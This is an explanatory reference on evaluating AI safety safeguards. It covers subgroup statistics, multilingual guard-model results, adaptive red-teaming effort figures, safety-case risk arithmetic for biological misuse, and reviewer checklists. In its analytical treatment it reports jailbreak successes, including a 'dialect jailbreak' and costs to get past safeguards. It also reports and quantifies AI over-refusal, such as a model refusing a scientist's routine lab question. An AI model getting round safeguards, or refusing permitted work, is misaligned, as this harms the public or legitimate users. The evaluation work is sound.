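A non-significant result can mean little. Olson and colleagues estimated that second-generation airbags raised the risk of death for children under six by 10%. The increase was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval ran from a 37% reduction to a 93% increase. Although the study was large, only 46 children under six had been sitting behind one of these airbags. The newer design may well have solved the problem, and its estimate was better than the older design's, but these data could not show that it had.

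A non-inferiority test checks whether something is worse than its comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. For the crisis feature, the operator might accept a rise in harmful replies of at most half a percentage point in any group. It then calculates a 95% interval for the change in each group, and a group passes only if the whole interval lies below that margin. For users who write in other languages, the interval from the small test extends to a rise of 4.4 points, so that group fails. The feature would have only about a 1% chance of passing by luck.

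When the sample is small, an ordinary test for harm can easily miss a bad safeguard, while a non-inferiority test is hard for any safeguard to pass. The side-effect check on Anthropic's automated training methods, described earlier, was an ordinary test, and methods that lost about 10 points passed it. With a non-inferiority test, the researchers would have set an acceptable loss, perhaps three points, and rejected any method whose results could not rule out a larger loss.

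Choosing the margin is a value judgement. A margin of half a percentage point would allow one extra harmful reply a day, or 365 a year, among the users who write in other languages, and some people would think that too many. The number of conversations the test needs depends on the margin and on how much the feature helps the group. If the feature makes no difference to a group with a 4% harm rate, showing that it raises the rate by no more than half a point takes about 24,100 conversations per version, compared with 6,000 for a margin of one point. If the feature lowers the group's rate to 2.2%, the half-point test takes only about 890 per version.

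Passing this test supports the claim that the feature makes no group much worse off. Claiming that it lowers harm in every group requires a significant reduction in each one. Claiming that all groups benefit equally requires a further test showing that the effects differ by less than a set margin.

### When every group has to pass

Suppose that the operator names five groups and tests each with 80% power. Even if the feature truly works in all five, the chance that all five tests succeed is

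0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

If a safeguard works in ten groups and each group's test has 80% power, the chance that all ten tests succeed is 11%. To have an 80% chance of success in all of five groups, the operator needs about 95.6% power in each, which takes 72% more conversations per group than 80% power does. If the safeguard lowers harm from 4% to 2.2% in every group, each group needs about 2,490 conversations per version, or 12,450 per version across all five. Testing only the average effect, with 80% power, takes 1,450 per version.

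A smaller study, with about 1,530 conversations per group, could show that the feature lowers harm on average and passes the half-point non-inferiority test in every group. This claim is weaker, but it still rules out a split like the one in the example.

One advantage of requiring the safeguard to pass in every group is that adding groups doesn't make a false claim more likely, so the usual 5% level is strict enough for each group's test.

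When a report ranks groups from best to worst, the gap between them can be due entirely to chance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the average gap between the best and worst languages was 9.2 percentage points, and with 400 it was 4.6.

Testers can estimate how large a gap between languages chance alone would produce by shuffling the results among the languages many times. Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing this estimate beside the observed gap, along with the worst language's error rate and its uncertainty interval. They calculate that detecting a language whose error rate is 10 percentage points above the others takes about 200 cases per language, and that detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

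### Safeguards tested in many languages

The best evidence on unequal protection concerns guard models, which are AI models that read messages and flag harmful ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available detection systems in English and ten other languages, using test sets largely written by native speakers. The cases included hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as abuse quoted in order to condemn it. The table gives selected results for a small and a larger version of one guard model, Qwen3Guard.

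| Language | Hate missed by the small version | Hate missed by the larger version | Harmless statements flagged by the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15% | 9% | 26% |
| German | 33% | 16% | 31% |
| Polish | 42% | 19% | 31% |
| Arabic | 50% | 63% | 29% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 72% | 77% | 20% |

An operator that upgraded to the larger version would see the average miss rate across the 11 languages fall from 33% to 24%, but the rate would rise in Arabic and Hindi, as it does for the smaller group in the invented example. With about 140 hateful statements per language, the increase in Hindi could easily be chance, though the increase in Arabic is less likely to be. Hindi also had the fewest harmless statements flagged, so a report that covered only false alarms would have made the safeguard seem to work best for Hindi speakers.

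The guard models are normally used to screen requests sent to a chatbot, so hate speech was a somewhat unfair test. Two of the three authors also work for a company that sells safety systems. But the test sets are public, and the gaps between languages are much larger than chance would produce.

The Hindi results are also the best evidence here on mixed writing. Many people write one language in another's script or switch languages within a sentence, but most safety tests leave such text out. One of the five systems was a list of offensive words that held its Hindi words in their native script, so it caught none of the hate written in Latin letters. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), cited by Sabadin and colleagues, found that prompts mixing languages led models to behave unsafely more often than English prompts did. An operator whose users mix languages would need to test such text separately.

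*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a system with and without its safeguard. The researchers started with questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. AI models used these questions to write safety rules and conversations that followed or broke the rules. The researchers then used machine translation to produce versions in ten African languages, and had various models judge whether each conversation broke its rules.

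Two of these models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, are OpenAI's general gpt-oss models with extra training for this kind of judgement. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Model | Everything in English | Rules in English, conversations in African languages | Everything in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
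| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| with safeguard training | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| with safeguard training | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

In English, the extra training improved the 120-billion-parameter model slightly. When both the rules and the conversations were in African languages, it lowered the model's performance by 12.6 points. An English-only test would have supported adopting the training. The pattern reversed in the 20-billion-parameter model, so nobody could have predicted the result from the method alone. The larger model's loss disappeared when the rules stayed in English, which suggests that keeping them in English would be a simple fix.

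Abdullahi and colleagues propose that heavy safety training overfits a large model to English patterns, but did not test this explanation. Their results for individual languages are also weaker evidence than the overall figures, since the test set has 435 items in Swahili and only 39 in Nyanja. One native speaker checked the translations in each of four languages, and nobody checked them in the other six.

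In *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the guard models tested had F1 scores of 53.1 or less, compared with about 50 for guessing.

The researchers also had chatbots answer the prompts, and found that many replies to dangerous requests were harmless only because they were garbled or incomplete. On a 100-point scale of language quality, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 74.1 in English and 8.4 in the African languages. A tester who counted unhelpful replies as refusals would overstate the model's safety. For the crisis feature, graders should score an unintelligible reply to a person in danger as a failure. Otherwise, a group could have a low harm rate only because the chatbot can't speak its language.

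Azime and colleagues also trained one small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on their prompts and suitable replies. Its score for telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages then rose from 75.5 to 86.8. This before-and-after test of a safeguard measures only how well the model recognises harmful prompts.

### Models tested with their safeguards built in

Other studies compare groups of users on a finished model. They can show that protection is unequal, but unless they also test the model without the safeguard, they can't show whether the safeguard narrowed the gap or caused it.

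In the largest joint exercise of this kind, government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's acceptable, and acceptance rates in other languages were generally within 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rate. Protection against trickery was the weakest, with only about half of replies acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models.

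English did worse than other languages on privacy, with an acceptability rate about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. But each language had at most 148 privacy prompts. By the reasoning in Sabadin and colleagues' simulations, ten equally protected languages would differ by roughly 9 to 11 points by chance at that sample size. This is therefore weak evidence that English speakers are worse protected, though it is a good reason not to assume that they are always the best protected.

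Vij and colleagues also compared an AI grader with the human annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. The AI grader often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. An error rate that varies this much between languages could create an apparent gap between two groups or hide a real one, so an operator should check its AI grader against people separately for each group. Counting phrases such as "I cannot" is also an unreliable way to detect refusals, because replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite.

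Unequal treatment also occurs within English. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), while others gave the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English. Only one of the models, Gemma 3, ever refused. Saying the user was Black raised its refusal rate by 7.5 points compared with saying the user was White. When prompts used dialect without stating an identity, the researchers' statistical model estimated a refusal rate near zero. They call this a "dialect jailbreak" because dialect seemed to get past the model's safety filters. The answers to dialect prompts were also slightly more negative in tone.

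The raw counts support a more modest conclusion. Of the 1,743 replies counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals on policy grounds. In the rest, the model mostly failed to complete the sentence for other reasons, for example by asking for the full prompt. It failed in this way 116 times for prompts in African American English, 95 times for standard English prompts that mentioned no identity and 16 times for prompts in Singaporean English, out of about 2,200 each. So Singaporean English made the model more willing to answer than standard English did, but African American English did not. Stating that the user was Black produced 630 such replies, so the biography seems to have caused most of these failures. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with help from an AI model, and real speakers may write quite differently.

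Some inequalities concern the people a prompt is about, who may not be the chatbot's users. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. In one case, an older Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The Indian model Airavata produced harmful content for 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability, about twice its overall rate.

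The paper concludes that models protect racial and religious groups better than disabled people, but DeepSeek-R1-7B did worst on prompts about Jewish people, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst on prompts about women. Llama's harmful reply rates ranged only from 0.04% to 0.20% across the groups that the paper mentions, whereas changing the AI judge moved its overall rate from 0.11% to 1.12%. Differences between groups are not good evidence of unequal protection when they are much smaller than the disagreement between judges.

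### Too many groups, too few people

One objection to testing every group is that critics can always suggest more traits to define groups by. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as being under 18 or having a hearing impairment, already produce 1,024 combinations. At 1,450 conversations per version for each combination, the operator would need about 1.5 million conversations per version.

The FDA accepts that users differ in unlimited ways and tells manufacturers to focus on characteristics that could particularly affect how people use the device, such as age, literacy, impairments and occupation. The operator can likewise focus on characteristics that affect the steps through which the crisis feature works, such as language, which affects several of them, and ignore others, such as eye colour. This will sometimes miss a group for a reason nobody anticipated, so the operator can also search half of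 its data for the groups that seem to do worst and then test only those groups on the other half. The claim should name the groups, since the operator can prove that the feature works for each of the five groups tested but not that it works for everyone.

Another objection is that some groups are too small to test properly. For example, deaf teenagers who write in Welsh will never produce thousands of risky conversations. There are several partial solutions.

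The operator can oversample, which means testing more conversations from a small group than its share of users. In the example, each version would need about 6,700 test conversations from people who write in other languages and 670 from people who write in English to give 80% power in both groups, a total of about 7,400 instead of 34,000. The operator then has to restore the 80:20 weighting when it calculates the average, or the feature would appear to raise harm from 4% to 4.7%. Oversampling works well with written test conversations, but it can't speed up a live trial. The smaller group has only 200 risky conversations a day, so it would still take about 67 days to supply enough for both versions.

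Pooled estimates use information from other groups. Each group's estimate becomes a mixture of its own result and the average, and its own result counts for more when the group is large. The weight on a group's own result is

v ÷ (v + s²)

Here v measures how much the true effect varies between groups, and s is the standard error, or typical chance error, of the group's own result. If effects typically vary by about one point, 290 conversations per version give the smaller group's result a weight of about 25%. Pooling roughly halves the uncertainty in that group's estimate.

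However, pooling pulls unusual groups toward the average. Suppose the test measured the smaller group's true one-point rise exactly. The pooled estimate would be 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1.8, a fall of 1.1 points. With 6,700 conversations, the group's own result would have a weight of 89%, and the pooled estimate would be a rise of about 0.7 points. Pooling is useful when there are many groups and good reason to think the safeguard works in much the same way for all of them. It is risky when the concern is that one group is different, so the operator should also publish the unpooled result.

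If the evidence remains too weak, the operator can narrow its claim to the groups it has tested. The claim is then honest, but the untested users still have the feature. The operator can also limit who gets the feature. Giving it only to people who write in English would lower the overall harm rate from 2.2% to 2.0%. If everyone else kept the old keyword filter, and it worked as well for them as it does on average, the overall rate would be about 1.6%. Restricting the feature by language is easy, but restricting it by age or illness is much harder because the operator may have to guess them, as OpenAI does with age for the teen version of ChatGPT.

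Finally, the operator can stop offering the chatbot to a group. The FDA allows a manufacturer not to design for people with certain limitations if the labelling clearly explains what abilities a user needs. But when testing finds a problem, the FDA accepts new wording as a fix only if the manufacturer supplies data showing that the wording works. By that standard, a notice that the chatbot is unsuitable for people in crisis would count for little until the operator had shown that people in crisis read it and went elsewhere for help.

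## Testing safeguards against people who try to defeat them

Unlike the crisis feature, a filter that stops a chatbot from helping anyone build a weapon has to work against people who try to get past it. Suppose the operator tests such a filter on a fixed list of dangerous requests and 2% get through. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts, each no better than the test prompts, has about a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so a fixed test set understates the risk.

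In adaptive testing, testers change their approach according to how the system responds, as real attackers would. Defences with good published scores have often failed against testers who adapted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Since a determined expert can nearly always get through, it is more useful to measure how much effort that takes than whether it is possible.

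AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's. The two systems differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show which layer of protection was responsible for the improvement.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures an attacker's effort as the estimated cost of using FAR.AI's automated tools to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the domains tested. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert testers found about ten times as many ways past the safeguards.

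Whether $14,000 or seven hours is enough depends on who the attackers are and how badly they want the information.

### The UK institute's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a process that begins with that question.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what it is assuming. "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" is a rule for users. The matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so.
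2. The developer lists its safeguards. Some stop people from getting harmful help out of the system, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. The developer collects evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, such as results from red teams and fixed test sets. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or check it.
4. The developer plans regular reassessments, because people will find new ways past the safeguards after release.
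5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim made in step 1. AISI also sees value in letting outsiders criticise the reasoning, and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

The steps don't say how many hours of resistance make a system safe enough.

### From red-team hours to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could argue that its AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The attackers in this example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Such a novice could afford the $14,000 that FAR.AI gives as a lower bound for the best-defended models.

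The expected harm per year in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. Only p(t) changes from one scenario to the next.

The developer first estimates the **risk without the assistant**. Experts supply all four inputs.

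The next step is to estimate the risk with the assistant unprotected. The developer tests a version trained to answer everything, and experts use the results to estimate a new, higher p(t).

The developer then measures how much the safeguards slow attackers down. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and each red teamer tries to get them answered in any wording and any order. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 according to how close it comes to the unprotected model's answer. This gives a curve for each red teamer of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer measures the time lost to account bans in a separate test and adds it to the curve.

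That cost **shifts the success curve**. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and could use Q of them a month, and getting past the safeguards for all r takes an extra time E(r). Then

p_protected(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r ÷ Q)

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer, and more of them give up first.

Finally, the developer subtracts the risk without the assistant from the risk with the protected assistant. It compares the result, the **remaining added risk**, with its limit.

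In a hypothetical example, experts expect 100 attempts a year, and each success would harm 1,000 people. An attacker could use 20 answers a month, and the red team needs about three days to get each one through the safeguards. A month of unprotected progress therefore takes three months with the safeguards on, so an attacker makes as much progress in nine months as they would in three without them.

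| Time spent on the attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With it unprotected | With it protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 9 months | 10 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected people harmed per year | | 80 | 760 | 130 |

The safeguards prevent an expected 630 casualties a year, which is 93% of what the unprotected assistant would add. The remaining added risk is 130 − 80 = 50 casualties a year. If the operator had set its limit on added risk at 100, it could release the assistant.

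The developer would also have to keep testing after release, because many more people will be trying to defeat the safeguards and one of them may publish a method that works. In the example, a method that defeated the safeguards completely would raise the added harm from 50 casualties a year to 680. Leaving the flaw unfixed for one month would add about 53 casualties, and six months would add 315. Clymer and colleagues have the red team continue throughout deployment, with access to whatever attackers can find online, and give the developer one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation of a total failure, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work.

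A month would be much too slow for harms that take only a few answers, such as instructions for suicide, so the operator couldn't use this argument for its crisis feature.

### The weakest inputs

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The experts' estimates are the most uncertain, since nobody can observe how many people would attempt an attack or how long they would persist. Red teaming cannot show whether these estimates are right, and the result depends on them. If 30 people a year rather than 10 were willing to spend nine months, the remaining added risk in the example would be 150, and the operator would exceed its own limit. If the chance of success without the assistant after nine months were 1% instead of 0.5%, the added risk would be zero.

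The red team is the other weak point, because real attackers may be more patient or have more help. Employees who own shares in the company may not want to find a flaw that delays a release. The example safety case therefore uses outside contractors, who earn a wage plus a bonus for defeating the safeguards, and a public competition that pays only for success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that many developers give testers at least the resources they expect attackers to have. This makes the estimate more cautious, though a paid tester might still give up sooner than someone with a grievance.

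The restriction to novices is a further assumption. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. An argument based on novices provides little evidence about such scientists, who start with a higher chance of success and may need different help.

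Cautious choices can compensate for some of this uncertainty, but Clymer and colleagues warn that an overly cautious model would keep raising false alarms. The model seems most useful for finding out which guesses the conclusion depends on, and an operator that published only the figure of 50 would be hiding that information.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

How much a safeguard reduces risk depends on how much the unprotected assistant helps attackers. If the unprotected assistant gave them no help, the two middle columns of the table would be identical, and a filter that blocked every dangerous request would prevent no harm.

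The best public laboratory measurement of that baseline comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to work on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial compares something close to the table's "unprotected" column with its "without the assistant" column.

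Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial was too small to show that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly, and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

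If that ratio applied to a whole attack in the invented example, the unprotected assistant would add about 34 casualties to the existing 80, or about 130 at the top of the range. The experts' figure was 680. The filter would still block the same requests, but it would prevent perhaps a twentieth of the harm it was claimed to prevent.

Forecasters made a similar mistake about the trial. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. They overestimated both rates and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear. Their error is direct evidence about how far to trust the expert estimates in a safety case.

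The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't show that today's models need no safeguards. It ended in August 2025, and several generations of stronger models have come out since. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. By contrast, AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, and that those who used it more did better. This doesn't show how many would have succeeded without the model, and the heavier users may have done better because they were keener. In Hong's trial, heavier use did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could check.

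Developers can still reasonably install safeguards before anyone has measured the danger, but such safeguards are best described as precautions against a risk that the model may pose. *BioTIER* reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 stronger protections because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training make progress towards known kinds of biological weapon. That is a judgement about the model's capability, and nobody has measured how much harm the protections prevent.

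SecureBio, the biosecurity group that wrote BioTIER, asks developers for versions of newer models without safeguards so it can measure the baseline. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, which would let outsiders judge the baseline as well as the safeguard.

The baseline also includes help from other companies' models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models and found that every open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests. It estimates that these models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. As they improve, attackers become more likely to succeed without the operator's assistant, so the assistant adds less risk. The operator's safety case would then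 become easier to make even though the overall danger had increased.

### Refusing legitimate scientists

Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about biology has a legitimate reason, so a strict filter mostly affects legitimate users. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models to explain a laboratory technique used to identify infections from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other models, including open-weight ones, all answered, and the expert who wrote the question rated two of those answers above the one from the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one judge, but it shows how a refusal can inconvenience a scientist without keeping the information from an attacker, who could also have used the open models.

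Developers know that safeguards can make models refuse harmless requests. Anthropic accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", a company safety leader said in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

How often models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the test. BioTIER includes 144 harmless prompts, some of them deliberately close to dangerous topics. SecureBio found that most models answered nearly all 144, that even the worst answered 75%, and that the wrongful refusals were concentrated among the prompts close to dangerous topics. A model can also become better at refusing dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when its refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30% over about three months.

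Tests built from research work show worse results. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI agent set-ups 61 routine analyses adapted from published papers, and refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. On 46 tasks that concealed a hazard, the range was 1% to 62%. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic found that 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same biology prompts. Some refusals may have been justified, because the prompts ranged from harmless to dual-use (useful for both good and harmful ends). Three of the models also failed to refuse prompts that every model should refuse, so a low refusal rate can mean weak safeguards.

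A refusal rate doesn't measure how much a refusal harms the person refused. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own results. The Beam model refused 62.9% of BioTIER's most dangerous prompts and gave the expected response to all but four of the 144 harmless ones (97.2%). A student who can look the answer up elsewhere loses a minute, but a clinician investigating an outbreak may lose much more.

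If the invented assistant receives 10 million legitimate biology questions a year and wrongly refuses 2.8% of them, as Beam did on the test, it will refuse 280,000. The rate for ordinary questions would probably be lower, since fewer of them come near dangerous topics. If the filter prevents 630 casualties, that is about 440 wrongful refusals per casualty prevented, which most people would accept. If the unprotected assistant would have added only 34 casualties, as the trial's pooled estimate implies, it is more than 8,000 per casualty prevented. Some people would accept that too, but they should know which casualty estimate the ratio is based on.

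Vetting users can reduce how often safeguards block legitimate work. Under BioTIER's scheme, models would refuse the most dangerous requests from general users, answer dual-use requests for verified researchers, and answer ordinary biology questions for everyone. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already run programmes that vet users for advanced capabilities. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose a similar tiered approach for specialised software, and note that controlling access also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool.

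Vetting can exclude legitimate users, such as students or independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. It can also admit the wrong people, as a credential check might have done with the scientists in Anthropic's five cases. The operator would need to test the version offered to vetted users separately, including how hard it is for the wrong person to get access.

### What developers should report

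The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, brought many of these points together in June 2026. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the observation that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It makes seven recommendations:

- Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with false-positive rates on harmless prompts.
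- They should report in a standard form how easily people can get past the safeguards, and how the model performs once someone has.
- They should report on each major form of deployment, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.
- They should specify how the requirements become stricter as a model gives more help with biology.
- They should explain how they reassess and update the safeguards after new findings.
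- As models become more capable, they should offer trusted access to vetted researchers.
- If they relax safeguards for those researchers, they should add other oversight to compensate.

An operator's report would improve most if it included false-positive rates and the time a novice needs to get past the filter. False-positive rates would show whether the safeguard refuses too many legitimate requests, and a good benchmark score is weak evidence if a novice can get past the filter in ten minutes. Stating which version was tested would stop a company from testing its best-protected version and letting readers assume that the result covers the others.

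GovAI's list doesn't set a pass mark, although the report outlines "safeguard levels" that might eventually provide one. GovAI also says current evaluations concentrate on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. An operator could therefore follow the reporting advice and still know little about whether its account bans work.

FAR.AI published a newer standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, with its leaderboard in July 2026. It lists known kinds of attack that a leading model should withstand using only defences that other developers already run. FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor, so a failure is informative but a pass does not certify that a model is secure. AISI had not listed a revised version of its five steps among its updates by late October 2026, though that month it set out plans to develop technical best practice with industry.

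## Judging a finished claim, before and after release

A regulator, corporate buyer or journalist usually receives a safeguard claim as a single sentence accompanied by a long document. Suppose the operator of the invented chatbot announces that its crisis-response feature "makes conversations 45% safer for all our users". A reviewer can check that sentence with eight questions, ordered this way because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, the sample size hardly matters if the test had no comparator.

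1. What exactly is the claim? "Safer" names no outcome, version or date. From the operator's data, the reviewer can rewrite it as a fall from 4% to 2.2% in the share of risky conversations containing a harmful reply. If the operator won't accept the rewritten sentence, the review can stop here.
2. Compared with what? The 4% is the rate with no protection at all. The old keyword filter achieved 1.9%, so replacing it with the feature would be a step backwards.
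3. What did the testers measure? They counted harmful replies in transcripts, and nobody asked users how they were afterwards.
4. How much testing was there? With 1,450 conversations per version, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 64%. The reviewer should also ask for the dated plan that fixed the outcome in advance.
5. Which users did the test cover? Among people who write in languages other than English, harmful replies rose from 4% to 5%, so "all our users" is false.
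6. What got worse? If the feature misfires in 0.5% of ordinary conversations, about 5,000 people in every million get a crisis message they didn't need.
7. Who ran the test? The reviewer needs to know who paid, who chose the conversations, who graded them and who could have blocked publication.
8. What did the operator leave out? Common omissions are earlier versions of the feature, abandoned tests and results for each group. Some details have to stay private, in which case the reviewer can ask which outsider has seen them.

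The operator could still honestly claim that, in its own tests, the feature lowered the rate of harmful replies to people writing in English to 1.5%, from 4% for a chatbot with no protection.

### A scale for the strength of a claim

The scale below is this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. It runs from a bare proposal to the strongest possible claim for a safeguard, with an example of the wording each grade permits.

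| Grade | Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Reasoning or experience | "Experts expect the feature to reduce harmful replies." |
| Tested | A measured failure rate without a comparator | "With the feature, 2.2% of our risky test conversations contained a harmful reply." |
| Shown in comparative tests | Enough tests with and without the safeguard, under the same conditions and a plan fixed in advance | "In tests, the feature lowered the share of risky conversations containing a harmful reply from 4% to 2.2%." |
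| Shown in a trial | Random assignment of people, and a measure of how they fared | "Users given the feature were less distressed two weeks later than users without it." |
| Shown in use | Measurements after release against a comparison group, with proof that the safeguard was running | "Since release, the feature has reduced distress among users who write in English." |
| Shown in use for all intended users | The same, with a good result in every named group and side effects within limits set in advance | "The feature reduces harm for all intended users", followed by the groups tested and the date |

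Each claim gets its own grade, so one safeguard can have several. The claim that the crisis feature reduces risk compared with an unprotected chatbot could be graded "shown in comparative tests". The claim that adding it to the keyword filter reduces risk further could be graded only "proposed", because the operator hasn't run the 16,400 conversations per version needed to test that.

Some safeguards, such as weapons filters, can't reach the upper grades because nobody can randomly assign would-be attackers to a filter or count the attacks it prevented. The best available claim for such a filter is about how much effort it takes to get past it, as in "with the filter on, our testers needed about three days to get each dangerous answer".

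### How medicine grades evidence

The World Health Organization and many panels that write treatment guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low.

Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies were badly run, their results conflict, the estimates are imprecise, or unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished. They also lower it for indirectness, meaning the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, most often because the effect is large. For example, the studies of infants sleeping on their front would start at low, but a threefold difference in the odds of death would usually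 raise their rating to moderate.

Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, which would be useful for safeguards. The operator's comparison could give high or moderate certainty that the feature reduces harmful replies to test conversations. Reviewers would rate the same comparison lower, for indirectness, as evidence that fewer users come to harm, because a harmful reply is only a proxy for harm to users.

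GRADE also separates certainty in the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. A panel can strongly advise against something on weak evidence if the possible harm is severe and avoiding it has almost no downside. This leaves decision-makers to settle who should bear the burden of proof.

GRADE rates how sure reviewers are about the size of an effect, while the scale above rates how close the evidence comes to real users. A reviewer could use both and call a claim "shown in comparative tests, moderate certainty". GRADE has the advantage of long use, whereas nobody has tested whether two reviewers would give the same claim the same grade on the scale above. But GRADE was built mainly for treatments that stay the same, and chatbots change over time.

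### Safety cases and combined evidence

A decision to release a system usually depends on many claims, and a safety case joins them into one argument. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports each claim.

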